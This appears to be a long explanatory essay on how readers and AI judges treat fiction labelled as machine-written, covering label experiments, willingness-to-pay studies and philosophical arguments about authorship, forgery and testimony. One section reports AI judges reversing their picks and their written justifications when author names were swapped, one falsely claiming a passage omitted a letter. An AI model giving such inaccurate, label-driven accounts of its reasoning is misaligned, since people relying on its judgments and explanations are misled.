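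A second experiment, with 489 Americans, found the same gap for stories about everyday life. For science fiction, the gap was only 0.17 and not statistically significant. Messingschlager and Appel suggest that readers find an AI more believable as an author of stories about robots and the future. The evidence for a difference between the genres was only moderate, so it is safer to say that the penalty was smaller for science fiction than to say there was none.

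In these experiments, readers in the AI group got a paragraph explaining that AI systems use algorithms to build new stories from the structures of existing ones, while the others got a few neutral facts about an invented author called Mika J. Baker. That unflattering paragraph may account for some of the penalty. The label made the stories less absorbing, but it did not reliably make readers less willing to share them.

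### Human judges and AI judges

Most of these experiments show each reader one text. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, had people choose between two, which let them measure the effects of the label and the text on the same scale. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. They took 30 versions from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest one in each of the same 30 styles. Then 556 people each judged five pairs, picking the passage that better matched the named style, such as Cockney or science fiction. One group saw no authors' names, another saw the correct ones, and a third saw them swapped. Haverals and Martin gave AI models the same task, and in a second study used 14 models as both writers and judges.

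The table shows how often each set of judges chose the AI passage.

| Judges | No names | Correct names | Swapped names | Shift from correct to swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 AI models, judging GPT-4 | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 AI models, judging one another | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

People slightly preferred GPT-4 when they didn't know who had written what. With correct names this preference disappeared, since 47.8% is not statistically different from an even split. A shift of 13.7 points means that most choices would probably have been the same whatever names people saw.

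The bias measured in human judges may partly reflect literary prestige, because the label on the human passage named Queneau. When Haverals and Martin repeated the test with AI judges, the bias stayed about the same with plain labels ("AI-authored" and "Human-authored"), and even with one that described the AI as award-winning. They did not repeat it with people, so the question remains open for human judges. Seeing both labels at once may also increase the bias. In experiments with visual art, *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* reports a weaker penalty for AI work when participants did not have to compare it directly with human work.

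All 13 AI models shifted more than people did. In the second study, models changed their choice in about a third of cases when the names on the same two passages were swapped. The models, unlike the human participants, also gave written reasons, and these reversed along with the names. On the Cockney exercise, models chose GPT-4's version 23% of the time when it was correctly labeled and 90% of the time when it carried a human name. They treated Wright's heavy phonetic spelling as a sign of commitment to the accent when the names were correct, but one model called the same spelling "nearly incomprehensible" when the names were swapped.

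When a model argued about clarity under both sets of names, it switched sides only 9% of the time, compared with about 30% when it argued about whether a passage obeyed its formal rule, even though a rule can be checked. One exercise bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's version contained nine. AI judges picked that version 29% of the time under GPT-4's name and 64% of the time under a human name, and one claimed that the passage had left the letter out. The models wrote these reasons after choosing, so the reasons show how the bias appears in explanations but may not show what caused the choice.

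Haverals and Martin suggest that post-training teaches models to defer to human judgment, and that models have also learned people's doubts about machine creativity from their training text. They did not test either explanation. A natural test would be to compare the same model before and after post-training.

AI judges therefore have two opposite biases. They overrated AI prose in several of the blind tests described earlier, but here they marked it down when they saw an AI named as the author. A leaderboard that lets its judge see who wrote each text could produce almost any ranking. A magazine would have the same problem if it used a model to sift submissions and showed it the authors' declarations about AI. The model might well mark down entrants who admit using AI more than a human editor would.

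### What readers say and what they pay

A lower rating matters to a writer mainly if it changes what people buy or read. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether it does, using real money. In December 2024 they gave 654 Americans the first half of a story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. GPT-4 had written it in the style of Jason Brown, an acclaimed short-story writer. All readers saw a short biography of Brown, but the researchers told only half of them that ChatGPT was the real author.

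The story broke off just as the professor began answering a student's email. Each reader then named the most they would give up from a 50-cent bonus to read the ending, and the longest they would spend copying out text for it, up to six minutes. A computer picked money or time and drew an amount at random. Readers whose limit was at least that high gave up that amount and got the ending, and the others did not get it. Readers had reason to name their true limits, because too low a limit could lose them an ending they wanted at the amount drawn, and too high a limit could make them give up more than they thought it was worth.

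Readers who saw the story labelled as AI-written rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, and found it especially lacking in authenticity, atmosphere and literary merit. But they offered nearly the same amount of money (averages of around 18 cents, 0.2 cents apart) and almost the same working time, and spent only about 2% less time reading. Afterwards, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. That group's ratings fell by half a standard deviation under the AI label, yet their offers hardly changed. Abel and Johnson conclude in *Would you read a story written by a machine?* (2025) that many consumers seem unwilling to pay more for human writing despite saying they would.

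That conclusion goes a little too far. In their data, a rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer about 4.8 cents higher, so a drop of 0.28 standard deviations in ratings should lower the average offer by only about 1.3 cents. The experiment could rule out only drops of more than 0.18 standard deviations in the money offered, or roughly two and a half cents. Readers may therefore have offered less by just the amount their ratings would predict, and the experiment could not have detected it. It does rule out a large money penalty, at least for a story people are already halfway through.

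Raj and his co-authors found something similar in one of their experiments, which let readers give up a ten-cent bonus to read another sample. The label had no detectable effect on how many readers did so. In that experiment, though, a plain AI label didn't reliably lower the ratings either.

In February 2025, Manewitsch and Kalb showed American book buyers a mock web page for a new book in their favourite genre. The page was the same except for the author's name, which was either a person's or an AI's. *Explaining Consumer Preferences for AI- and Human-Authored Books* reports that the buyers would pay an average of $19.76 for the human book and $14.13 for the AI one, about 28% less. Their interest in reading it was 3.78 on a seven-point scale for the human book and 2.84 for the AI one. *Consumer Response to AI-Generated Books in a Pressured Market*, by Manewitsch, Kalb and Kaiser, adds that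 people who had to choose between two books at the same price preferred the human one.

Nobody actually paid these prices, and people often overstate what they would spend. Part of the gap between the two studies could also come from whether people judged the book before or after reading any of it. Manewitsch and Kalb's buyers expected the AI book to be worse by 0.77 standard deviations, nearly three times the rating penalty among people who had read some of Abel and Johnson's story. Buyers who haven't opened a book know little besides its cover, description and author's name, while readers ten pages in can also judge the prose. Abel and Johnson warn that their result may not apply to the decision to start reading, so the label probably hurts a book most when people are deciding whether to buy it.

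A label can only do harm if people notice it. Of the 1,333 buyers who passed an attention check, Manewitsch and Kalb dropped 232, or 17%, for misidentifying the author. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) dropped 14% of their readers for the same reason, even though the name appeared directly above a 200-word story. Dropping them makes sense when measuring the effect of a belief about the author, but in a real shop those people would buy the book anyway, so a label's average effect on sales should be smaller than the published figures.

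### Setting the penalty against the blind advantage

General readers tend to prefer AI prose slightly when they don't know its source, and to mark it down slightly when they do. The 6.2% penalty can't be compared with the 6% by which Sears and Weisberg's readers rated ChatGPT's stories above human ones, because both percentages depend on where the rating scale starts. Their similarity therefore doesn't show that the two effects cancel out. On a scale from 1 to 7, a drop of a third of a point from an average of 5.3 is 6.2%. If the same scale ran from 0 to 6, the average would be 4.3 and the same drop would be nearly 8%.

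Experiments that vary both the text and the name avoid this problem, but the two available ones had conflicting results. In Sears and Weisberg's, AI stories came out ahead even when they were labeled as AI. In Haverals and Martin's, AI's advantage disappeared when the texts were labeled correctly. The first measured quality and the second measured style, and the human writers they compared with AI were also quite different.

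The outcome must also depend on how good the AI text is. As a rough illustration, correct names in the Queneau experiment cut the odds of choosing the AI passage by about a quarter. If the same cut applied to the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, general readers' preference for prompted AI prose would fall from 57% to about 50%, and their preference for fine-tuned prose from 70% to 63%. The trained readers' 58% would fall to about an even split. Nobody has run this test, and trained readers might react more strongly to an AI label. Readers might also resent a fine-tuned imitation of a living author more than a pastiche of Queneau.

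The label experiments don't measure how good AI writing is. Raj made this point to Dolan (2026), explaining that *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* held the writing constant throughout. Readers could penalize the AI label by any amount whether AI prose is worse than human prose or much better. The experiments also don't show whether marking a text down for its origin is prejudiced or reasonable.

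### Will the penalty fade?

If the penalty comes mostly from unfamiliarity, it should shrink as people get used to AI writing. Arranging the experiments by date is a way to check this.

| When people took part | Study | What it measured | Penalty (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2022 | Messingschlager and Appel | Absorption, everyday fiction | 0.45 |
| March 2023 to June 2024 | Raj and colleagues | Ratings | 0.24 |
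| December 2024 | Abel and Johnson | Ratings | 0.28 |
| April to June 2025 | Haverals and Martin | Choice between two passages | 0.28 (a similar measure for choices) |
| May 2025 or later | Todasco and Cesare | Ratings | 0.14, not significant |

The drop in the last row probably isn't evidence of a penalty. Todasco and Cesare's 254 readers gave the AI-labelled stories an average of 4.52, about 4% lower than the 4.72 they gave the human-labelled ones. But the readers were split into three groups of about 80, and a study of that size would detect a penalty as large as the one Raj's team found only about one time in three. Stories with no author's name got the lowest average, 4.37, though this difference could also be chance.

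Early results from Raj's team don't suggest a steady decline in the penalty either. *Art-ificial Intelligence*, a March 2023 preprint by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reported that disclosing AI use had no meaningful effect on how people evaluated creative writing. The team found a consistent penalty only in later experiments. The researchers suggest that readers may have reacted differently while ChatGPT was still new, so familiarity may at first have created the penalty.

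Within single studies, knowing about AI makes little difference. Abel and Johnson found no significant variation by age, education, reading habits or familiarity with AI, and Raj's team found no consistent variation by demographics or experience with AI tools. Manewitsch and Kalb also found that familiarity and expertise with AI mattered little.

Liking AI seems to matter more, though the evidence is mixed. Among the quarter of Manewitsch and Kalb's buyers most positive about AI, the price gap shrank from $5.50 to $1.79. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, the readers keenest on AI recommended AI-labelled stories as readily as human ones. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) cites research by Schilke and Reimann in which people with positive attitudes to AI lost less trust in an author who disclosed using it. But Messingschlager and Appel found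 that attitude to AI made no difference to the penalty.

Manewitsch and Kalb assume that the public will come to resemble today's AI enthusiasts, so they expect the penalty to shrink but not disappear. That assumption is reasonable for a product that nearly everyone eventually adopts, but weaker if enthusiasts differ from other people in temperament, because many people could then still dislike AI after it becomes common. The penalty could even grow. In the experiments on visual art, people rated work labelled human-made as more creative after seeing work labelled AI-made, so a large increase in AI books might make a human author's name more valuable.

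Readers' beliefs about effort are another reason to expect some penalty to last. Todasco and Cesare asked readers how long the author had spent on the story. The typical guess was 148 minutes when the story carried a human name, 75 when it carried no name and 6 when it carried Claude's. People who guessed longer times enjoyed the story more. Better prose won't change the belief that a machine produced it in a few seconds. Telling readers that somebody had spent a year revising an AI draft might help, but none of these experiments tried that.

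In practice, most books carry no AI label. MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, notes that neither Amazon nor authors typically disclose AI writing, so sales there don't test the penalty, and customers have to guess. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of marketplace reviews, describes Amazon as a place where any title can come under suspicion. Since most readers guess about as well as chance, suspicion would hurt human-written books about as often as AI-written ones. The penalty could then stay as strong as ever for each suspected book and still give human writers no advantage, unless they could reliably prove which books were theirs.

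## Arguments over whether a text's origin matters

Experiments with authorship labels can show how much lower readers rate a story when they think a machine wrote it, but not whether they are right to do so. That depends on whether readers ought to consider a text's origin when judging it, which critics and philosophers were debating long before language models existed.

Suppose that two 80,000-word novels are identical, word for word. A retired ferry operator wrote one over four years, after her brother's death. A language model wrote the other in an hour from a one-line request, without access to her text. In both books the narrator runs a river ferry, loses a brother and remarks in the third chapter that nobody writes letters any more. Such a coincidence will never happen, but in this case the books differ only in origin, so anyone who treats them differently must be doing so because of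 who or what wrote them.

People who disagree about this pair may be answering different questions:

- Quality: is the ferry operator's novel better than the model's?
- Reasons to care: does a reader have more reason to read, reread or treasure the ferry operator's novel?
- Deception: does a publisher wrong readers by putting a person's name on the model's novel?

Someone could consistently answer no to the question about quality and yes to the other two. Critics of real books can also separate these questions. In *The Part About the Machines*, Tipismana Urbano (2026) calls a prizewinning novel by the Peruvian writer David Silva Rojas "a pretty bad book" and, separately, finds it hard to believe that AI did not help to write it. Silva Rojas denies using AI, and the publisher has upheld the award.

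### The case that only the text counts

Wimsatt and Beardsley (1946), in *The Intentional Fallacy*, objected to critics who judge a poem by asking what the poet meant to do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Somebody designed the poem, but the cause of a thing is not a standard for judging it.
2. If the poet succeeded, the poem itself shows what the poet was trying to do. If the poet failed, the critic has to look outside the poem for an intention that never took effect in it.
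3. A critic should therefore judge a poem like "a pudding or a machine", by whether it works.
4. A poem consists of public language, so once it is out in the world it belongs to the public, and the author has no special authority over it.

By this standard the two ferry novels do not differ. Wimsatt and Beardsley also answer the objection that the remark about letters means more coming from a person. They argue that readers should attribute the thoughts in a poem to its speaker, and to the author only by biographical inference. The remark therefore belongs to the narrator in both books.

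But they also allow that how an author used a word, and what the author associated with it, can be part of the word's meaning. Suppose that crews on the ferry operator's river say a boat is "crossing light" when it carries no passengers, and the narrator crosses light on the morning after the funeral. In the ferry operator's book, the phrase describes an empty boat. The model may have learned the crews' idiom from some document, or it may have produced the phrase to describe the dawn. So even critics who ignore intention could decide that the same sentence means different things in the two books.

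The French critic Roland Barthes went further in *The Death of the Author* (1967). He quotes a sentence from a Balzac story about the charms of a woman who is really a castrato in disguise, and asks whether the speaker is the deceived hero, Balzac the man, Balzac the professional author or the common wisdom of the time. Nobody can tell, and Barthes thinks this is true of all literary writing. He argues that a text is "a tissue of quotations" from the surrounding culture, and that a writer can only mix what others have already written. He thinks naming an author makes readers suppose that the text has one final meaning, when it is the reader who brings the quotations together and gives the text its unity.

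This nearly describes a language model. In *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell discusses a book by Leif Weatherby that makes the connection. Weatherby argues that language models show that a system of signs can generate new writing without anybody intending it, so the theorists were right a few decades early. But he also holds that a poem unites poetry with an intention, so a model can write poetry but only a person can write a poem. By the same rule, the ferry operator wrote a novel and the model produced novelistic prose.

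Barthes makes the two ferry novels equal by lowering the human author to the machine's level. If the ferry operator was only mixing quotations, the model lacks nothing that she had. Readers who believe she did more will find little in the essay to change their minds, because Barthes asserts the point more than he argues for it. His reader is also an abstraction, "without history, biography, psychology", while real readers wonder who they are listening to. *The Empirical Triumph of Theory* raises a related doubt. If authors mattered as little as Barthes claims, developers would not have needed to turn GPT-3, which merely continued texts, into ChatGPT, a character people could talk to.

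The philosopher Alfred Lessing reached a similar conclusion about painting in *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965). In the best-known case of forgery, a fake Vermeer by the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren went on show in Rotterdam in 1937, and one authority called it Vermeer's masterpiece. Van Meegeren confessed only after the war, when he was accused of selling a Dutch national treasure to the enemy. Lessing argues that being a forgery is a fact about how a painting came to exist, and that learning it changes nothing a viewer can see. Since he thinks aesthetic merit depends on what the viewer can see, he concludes that the fake is as good as it ever was. It lacks originality, because Vermeer had worked out that way of painting centuries earlier, but Lessing regards this as a matter for art history.

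Lessing's argument implies that the model's novel has every merit of the ferry operator's, and that it is a forgery only if somebody lies about its origin. The argument's weakest assumption is that merit depends only on what people can perceive. This is plausible for colour and composition, but readers of a novel have to work out what the sentences mean, and the meaning may depend on facts that are not on the page.

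### The case that history is part of the work

Jorge Luis Borges imagined two identical texts in his 1939 story *Pierre Menard, Author of the Quixote*. Menard, a French writer of the early twentieth century, sets out to write *Don Quixote* without copying it, and manages two chapters and part of a third that match Cervantes word for word. The narrator reads a phrase calling history the mother of truth as a conventional flourish when Cervantes writes it, but as a startling claim that history creates truth instead of recording it when it comes from Menard, a contemporary of the philosopher William James. He also finds Menard's style worse, because Cervantes wrote the ordinary Spanish of his day and Menard's Spanish is archaic and affected.

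Borges's narrator is a comic pedant, and the story is partly a joke about critics, but its point about meaning still holds. The ferry operator has her narrator remark that nobody writes letters any more, and she is old enough to have written to her brother and to miss his replies. The model has no such past, but it learned from documents in which many people complain about the disappearance of letters. A critic could read its sentence as a sign of how common that complaint has become. By Borges's method, the novels would be two different books, but this wouldn't settle which is better.

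In *The Transfiguration of the Commonplace* (1981), the philosopher Arthur Danto imagined a row of identical red canvases. One shows the Red Sea after the Israelites have crossed it and the Egyptians have drowned. Another is a still life of a red tablecloth, a third is a minimalist abstraction, and the last is simply a surface with red paint on it. They look the same, but the first three are different works and the last is not a work at all. Danto argued that the difference, which can't be seen, lies in what each canvas is about, and that this depends on who made it, when, and under what theory of art.

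If Danto's argument is right, the model's novel might be like the surface that merely has paint on it. That is harder to believe of 80,000 English words than of a red rectangle. A red canvas can be about almost anything, so its subject depends on its maker, but a novel about a ferry is about a ferry whoever wrote it, because its words have public meanings. Origin should therefore matter most for very short or very plain works and less for long novels.

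Kendall Walton's *Categories of Art* (1970) describes one way a work's origin could affect its quality. Walton imagines a society that has no paintings but makes reliefs called guernicas, which have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* on surfaces that bulge in various ways. These people would see Picasso's painting as a flat guernica, and it would probably strike them as cold or lifeless, not violent. Europeans expect paintings to be flat, so they notice the figures instead. How a work looks therefore depends on the category people see it in. Walton thinks some categories are more correct than others, depending partly on what the artist intended and which categories the artist's society recognised.

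In 2026 it isn't clear which category the model's novel belongs to. If readers treat it as a novel like any other, it has the same qualities as the ferry operator's. But they may come to see AI fiction as a separate category, in which fluent sentences and an even tone are standard, as flatness is for paintings. Fluency would then stop counting as a merit, and readers could, without snobbery, find a spiteful remark by the narrator bold in the model's novel and ordinary in the ferry operator's.

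Walton's test for the correct category is hard to apply here, because it relies partly on the artist's intention, and the only person involved typed one line. The public categories are also still forming. France's Prix Pascal, which accepts only fiction written by a language model and asks entrants for their prompts, helps to establish a separate category. Dancey-Downs, in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, calls the prize "a dispiriting provocation".

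### Art as achievement

Denis Dutton argues in *Artistic Crimes* that a work's origin is part of the work. In his example, Smith is transfixed by a new recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Etudes* and praises the pianist's speed. Jones then tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the recording, and Smith loses his enthusiasm. Dutton thinks this reaction is right, though on Lessing's principles Smith is confused, because the sounds have not changed.

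Dutton argues that every artwork is the end product of something a person did, and is in that sense a performance. Judging whether a performance succeeds requires some idea of what the performer was trying to do and under what limits. Part of the achievement in playing Liszt is producing the notes with ten fingers. For Dutton, a forgery is wrong mainly because it misrepresents an achievement, and a speeded-up recording is wrong for the same reason, even if it names the right pianist.

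The difference affects which words people can use to describe a work. Dutton borrows an example from the philosopher John Dewey, in which an object that people had admired as a primitive artefact turns out to be a natural accident. They can still call it jagged or even graceful, but no longer energetic, economical or witty. Similarly, a critic who praised the ferry novel's funeral chapter as restrained might have to withdraw the word on learning that a model wrote it, if restraint means that somebody felt more than they put down. The critic could still call the chapter short and sad.

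Walton commented on an early version of Dutton's article that making the Grand Canyon would hardly be an achievement for an omnipotent God, because the result is "too easy to be impressive". Many readers probably feel the same way about a novel written in an hour. But ease can't be the whole explanation, because a gifted novelist who finishes a book in three weeks has achieved no less than a slower writer who spends ten years on a similar one.

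Dutton's position is also more accommodating to machines than it first appears. He says that Smith may later come to admire the engineers, and that speeded-up recordings might one day become normal, as airbrushes and synthesizers did. He does not think misattribution always matters. If Shelley turned out to have written some competent lines credited to Keats, the lines would not need radical reassessment, because the achievement would be similar. So describing the model's novel correctly would not make it worthless. The novel would be an achievement by the people who built the model, and it would rest on the work of the many writers the model learned from.

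Dutton would not accept that all this is separate from quality. He regards reference to origins as part of the concept of art, and thinks that people who deny this are attacking the idea of art itself. But he concedes that one can admire a work without enjoying it, and his two kinds of value are easy to separate in the ferry novels. The plot is equally gripping in both, though only the ferry operator deserves admiration for having turned her loss into it. That is a good reason for some readers to prefer her book, and it does not matter to a reader who wants a good story for a train journey.

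### Who is speaking, and who is choosing

Other critics think the model's novel fails at a more basic level, because nobody is saying anything in it. Bunz (2026), in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things*, argues that the meaning a model calculates is situated in our world in a fundamentally different way from human meaning, even if the two look alike on the surface. The most radical version of this view comes from *Against Theory* (1982), in which the critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagined that retreating waves had left a Wordsworth poem on the sand. As Timothy Bewes describes their argument in *What if?*, a critical reply to Michaels, either something with intentions made the marks, such as a living sea or the poet's ghost, or the marks are accidental and only resemble words. Knapp and Michaels think that a text's meaning simply is what its author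 intended, so words without an author cannot mean anything.

On this view, the ferry operator wrote a novel, and the model produced a long series of marks that look like one. But the comparison with waves is weak, because waves have no connection with English. A model's output depends on millions of people who meant what they wrote, on developers who chose which replies to reward, and on somebody who wanted a book about a ferry. Although none of these people meant the sentence about letters, it is hardly an accident.

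The model may also have something like intentions. In the couplet experiment, it had its rhyme ready before it began the line, which is at least a plan. According to one paper, a language model's text has no intention to communicate behind it, and no picture of the world or of what the reader is thinking. The part about the world is hard to defend for a model that can keep track of what Linda doesn't know about David. It is still unclear whether planning a rhyme amounts to meaning something by it.

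The dispute may change very little about how people read. Knapp and Michaels think that nobody can read without assuming an intention, and Bewes quotes their remark that the stakes in the battle over intention "don't exist". If they are right, the model's readers will assume an author and follow the same story as the ferry operator's readers do. The dispute seems to matter more in law. *Against Theory, now with bots!* criticises two legal theorists, Collins and Skover, who want American free-speech protection to cover machine output because its recipients find it meaningful.

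In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang proposes that art results from making a lot of choices, an argument based on choices rather than meanings. A writer makes roughly one choice per word, so a 10,000-word story takes around 10,000, while a 100-word prompt contains about 100 and the program has to fill in the rest. By this count, the ferry operator made some 80,000 choices and the person who typed the one-line request made perhaps fifteen.

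Chiang's count of choices works better as an account of how much of a book comes from a person. It can't be an argument about quality. If more choices always made a better book, the better of two novels with the same words would be the one that took more choices, though no sentence in it would show this.

Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, answered that AI art is real but not revolutionary. A more specific reply is that people who use models also make choices, often far more than their first prompt suggests. The novelist Christopher Sorrentino describes doing so in The Yale Review's *How LLMs Set My Fiction Free* (2026). For one story, he had GPT-4 write roughly twenty versions of a scene in which a family sits down to a holiday meal, then kept eight and revised them line by line. For another story, of twenty pages, his exchanges with the much older GPT-2 ran to more than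 eighty pages. When a man called Lance, whom Sorrentino had not invented, appeared in the model's output, he kept prompting until Lance had a history, then built part of the plot around him.

By Chiang's own measure, Sorrentino's line-by-line revision contributes many times more than selecting drafts. In Sui's test, a typical word in a *New Yorker* sentence was about as hard to predict as one of 22 equally likely words. Picking the best of twenty drafts therefore narrows the possibilities about as much as choosing a single word. Picking eight drafts out of twenty can be done in 125,970 ways, which is equivalent to choosing nearly four words. Counting options is a crude measure, because it gives the decision to kill the brother, which shapes a whole novel, no more weight than the choice of an adverb. Still, it suggests that somebody who only selects among finished drafts has contributed little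 by Chiang's standard.

Responsibility may be a better measure of authorship than the number of choices. Irvin (2005), in *Appropriation and Authorship in Contemporary Art*, asks why an artist who openly copies existing images is the author of the result while a forger is not. Irvin answers that artists bear ultimate responsibility for whatever objectives they pursue, whereas the activity of forgery sets the forger's main objective. Sorrentino decided to look for what he calls the "wrong" output and make something coherent from it, so he is clearly the author of his stories. The person who typed one line about a ferry is responsible for very little except the decision to publish.

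### Meaning that nobody intended

Readers also find things in books that their authors did not put there. Bewes gives the example of Toni Morrison, who in *Playing in the Dark* finds the history of African Americans in works by Edgar Allan Poe, Willa Cather and Ernest Hemingway, whatever those authors intended. Bewes concludes that an author's intentions contribute to a work's meaning but do not determine it.

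A model's text can hold unintended meaning too. In a passage that Farrell quotes, Weatherby describes asking a model about a colleague's book on the philosopher Theodor Adorno and mathematics. The model kept attributing to the colleague the view that mathematics is "socially constructed", which he does not hold. Weatherby guesses that it was repeating what scholars and far-right conspiracy theorists usually write when those subjects meet. The mistake therefore reveals something about the culture, much as Morrison's readings do.

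Effects on the reader don't need an intention either. Bhatta Nayaka, an Indian philosopher who lived more than a thousand years ago, located *rasa*, the aesthetic flavour of a play, in the spectator and not in the characters. The New Republic's *AI and the End of the Human Writer* uses his theory to ask whether we will still value a reader's experience if a chatbot's story caused it. The essay's author first wanted to say that machine texts must be hollow, because a machine cannot lose a friend or twist an ankle. The ferry novels show the problem with that claim, because if the hollowness were in the text, the ferry operator's book would be hollow too.

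A text can also move a reader who knows that an AI wrote it. *Artificial Fiction* (Bornfree, 2022) recalls a man who customised an AI to chat in the voice of his dead fiancée. He knew he was talking to an AI, and in Bornfree's view he experienced a true catharsis.

A commenter on Farrell's essay, who studied at Bologna when the novelist and theorist Umberto Eco taught there, gives a reason not to discard intention altogether. Theorists of signs had hoped to explain meaning without guessing at anyone's thoughts, but they found that understanding even very simple sentences requires guessing what somebody is trying to say. Readers of the model's novel still have to do this, but they can guess what the narrator, a fictional person, is trying to say, as they do in any novel. This works well for fiction but much less well when the "I" in a text is supposed to be real.

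### Testimony

Wimsatt and Beardsley made an exception for practical messages, which succeed "if and only if we correctly infer the intention". Barthes likewise restricted his claim to writing that does not aim to act directly on reality. Both limits allow a text's origin to matter in memoir, reporting and apology.

Suppose the two ferry books are memoirs, and both contain the sentence "I was at the wheel when my brother went over the side." The sentence is true in the ferry operator's book but false in the model's, because no one who was at the wheel wrote the model's book. It would still be false there if the accident had really happened to somebody. Identical sentences can therefore differ in truth, which is one of the most basic differences two texts can have.

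If an account has no witness, readers also lose their reason to believe it. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), the philosopher Richard Moran argues that telling someone something differs from giving them evidence such as a photograph, because the teller assures them it is true and accepts responsibility if it is false. A witness therefore matters both because they were there and because they are answerable for the account, and kinds of writing differ in how much they need each.

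A memoir needs an author who lived through the events and wrote the sentences. A news report needs somebody to have seen or checked the facts, but that person doesn't have to write it. The Associated Press uses AI to generate reports on corporate earnings, and few people can feel cheated, because the figures come from the companies and the agency answers for mistakes. But if a model composed an eyewitness account of a flood without a witness, it would be worthless as reporting, even if every detail happened to be right.

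The origin of an apology can matter even when the sender stands behind it. A man who signs a machine-written letter saying he is sorry for neglecting his sister has apologised, and she can hold him to it. But his signature doesn't show that he has thought about what he did, which is a large part of what she wanted. Writing the letter himself would have shown that to some degree, so she might reasonably prefer two clumsy lines of his own.

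Readers do not need a thriller's author to have lived through its events, so the argument from testimony gives no reason to distinguish between two identical thrillers by their origin. The argument applies partly to many literary novels. Readers of the ferry operator's novel may assume that its account of night shifts and fog comes from experience, and Simbarashe Kundizeza defended his prize story partly by saying that it drew on his family's life. The model's account of fog may be just as accurate, because the model learned from people who had steered through it. But that account is secondhand, and readers cannot identify or question the people it came from.

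### Why a reader might still prefer the person

*AI and beauty* (Wageman, 2026) gives a reason to care about origin that applies even to pure fiction. Wageman, an English teacher, took the New York Times quiz and was drawn to a plain passage but suspected that AI had written it. Wageman chose the other passage, a difficult one by Cormac McCarthy, and then wondered what the choice was meant to prove.

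The essay answers that a text's origin affects how readers handle difficulty. A reader who struggles with a confusing paragraph by McCarthy presumes that a complicated mind is behind it and keeps going. The same paragraph from a machine would look like an error, and Wageman could not have finished McCarthy's last novels believing that AI had written them. If the ferry novel has a baffling chapter that makes sense only at the end, the ferry operator's readers will probably persist and be rewarded, while the model's readers may give up and get less out of the same text.

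This rule is sensible for readers with limited time, but it is fallible, since the baffling chapter is worth the effort in both books. The rule would weaken if readers found that difficult writing by models was often worth the effort. Wageman's other reason, a hunger for a "strange meeting with another person's consciousness", would not weaken in the same way. Even if a future model were conscious, its readers would not be meeting someone who had lost a brother.

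A text's origin can matter to its writer for reasons unrelated to readers. The New Republic's essay retells the case of Jennifer Lepp, who wrote a paranormal mystery every nine weeks and let an AI tool write more and more of the prose. She stopped dreaming about her characters, and the books no longer felt like hers. Four years of writing may have helped the ferry operator understand her brother's death, a benefit the person who typed one line did not get.

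### Whether hiding the author is wrong

Misleading readers about a text's origin can wrong them whether or not origin affects quality. A cook who falsely tells a vegetarian that a soup contains no meat wrongs her, even if the soup is good and she can't taste the meat. Readers who buy the model's novel under the ferry operator's name are wronged in the same way if they wanted a book by a person. Even Lessing could accept this, since he denies only that a fake is a worse painting.

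It is less clear when silence about a text's origin becomes deception. Publishers have no duty to disclose every fact that some reader might care about, but many readers care about origin, and a person's name on a cover normally implies that a person wrote the book. That implication rests on convention, which can change. Few readers are shocked to learn that a celebrity's memoir had a ghostwriter, and the celebrity is still accountable for it. If half the novels in a shop were machine-written and everybody knew it, an unlabelled book would imply nothing about whether a person wrote it. In 2026, an unlabelled book still strongly suggests a human author. Dancey-Downs considers it plain deceit to pass off machine writing as human, whereas entrants for the Prix Pascal must declare their methods and so deceive nobody.

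A work's presentation can mislead an audience even when the work is credited to the right person. Dutton gives the example of a musician who announces an improvisation and then plays a piece prepared in advance. Every note is the musician's own, but the audience is wrong about what they are hearing. A novelist who let a model write most of a book and then described spending years writing it alone would mislead readers in the same way, even if the name on the cover belonged to the only person involved.

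The harm can extend beyond the buyers of one book. *Forgery and Aesthetic Understanding* argues that undetected forgeries do more damage than philosophers usually recognise, because people develop their taste partly from what experts present as good and genuine. Van Meegeren's career shows how this can happen. His first fake Vermeer was plausible, though the faces already had traits of his own style. Each painting that experts accepted made the next look more authentic, so he could drift further from Vermeer. Dutton thinks some of the late ones are so poor that it is hard to see how they fooled anybody.

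Machine-written novels that readers believe are human could shift their sense of human prose in the same way. A reader who has learned from a dozen of them how a grieving narrator sounds may find the ferry operator's narrator unconvincing wherever she departs from the pattern. Wageman fears a more general effect, that suspecting a text is all surface makes it harder to engage with any writing. The ferry operator would then lose readers because of the machine-written novels.

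## Legal and economic evidence on what would follow

How much income novelists could lose to machine-written books depends on how good AI writing becomes. If it merely passes for human writing, it adds low-priced competitors. If general readers prefer it, it could also take sales from human writers, and if trained readers prefer it, it could take commissions. As of December 2026, there is direct evidence about costs, how many writers use AI, and what courts have decided. Evidence about sales and incomes is thin, and nearly everything about what would follow if readers came to prefer AI writing is inference.

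### If AI text merely passes for human

Passing for human matters commercially because the text is so cheap. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words costs $25 to $276, with a median of $81. The MFA writers in their experiment would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. Training costs $25 per million tokens of the author's text, and generating the words costs $3. The total is therefore about $25 for Tulathimutte's 0.89 million tokens and about $276 for Pamuk's 10.9 million. Training happens only once, so a second novel in the same voice would cost another $3.

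The $25,000 figure is less reliable. It works out at 25 cents a word, but a writer who got $75 for a full 450-word excerpt earned about 17 cents a word. Few novelists are paid by the word. Most write the book first and hope for an advance, which may be far lower than $25,000 or, occasionally, far higher.

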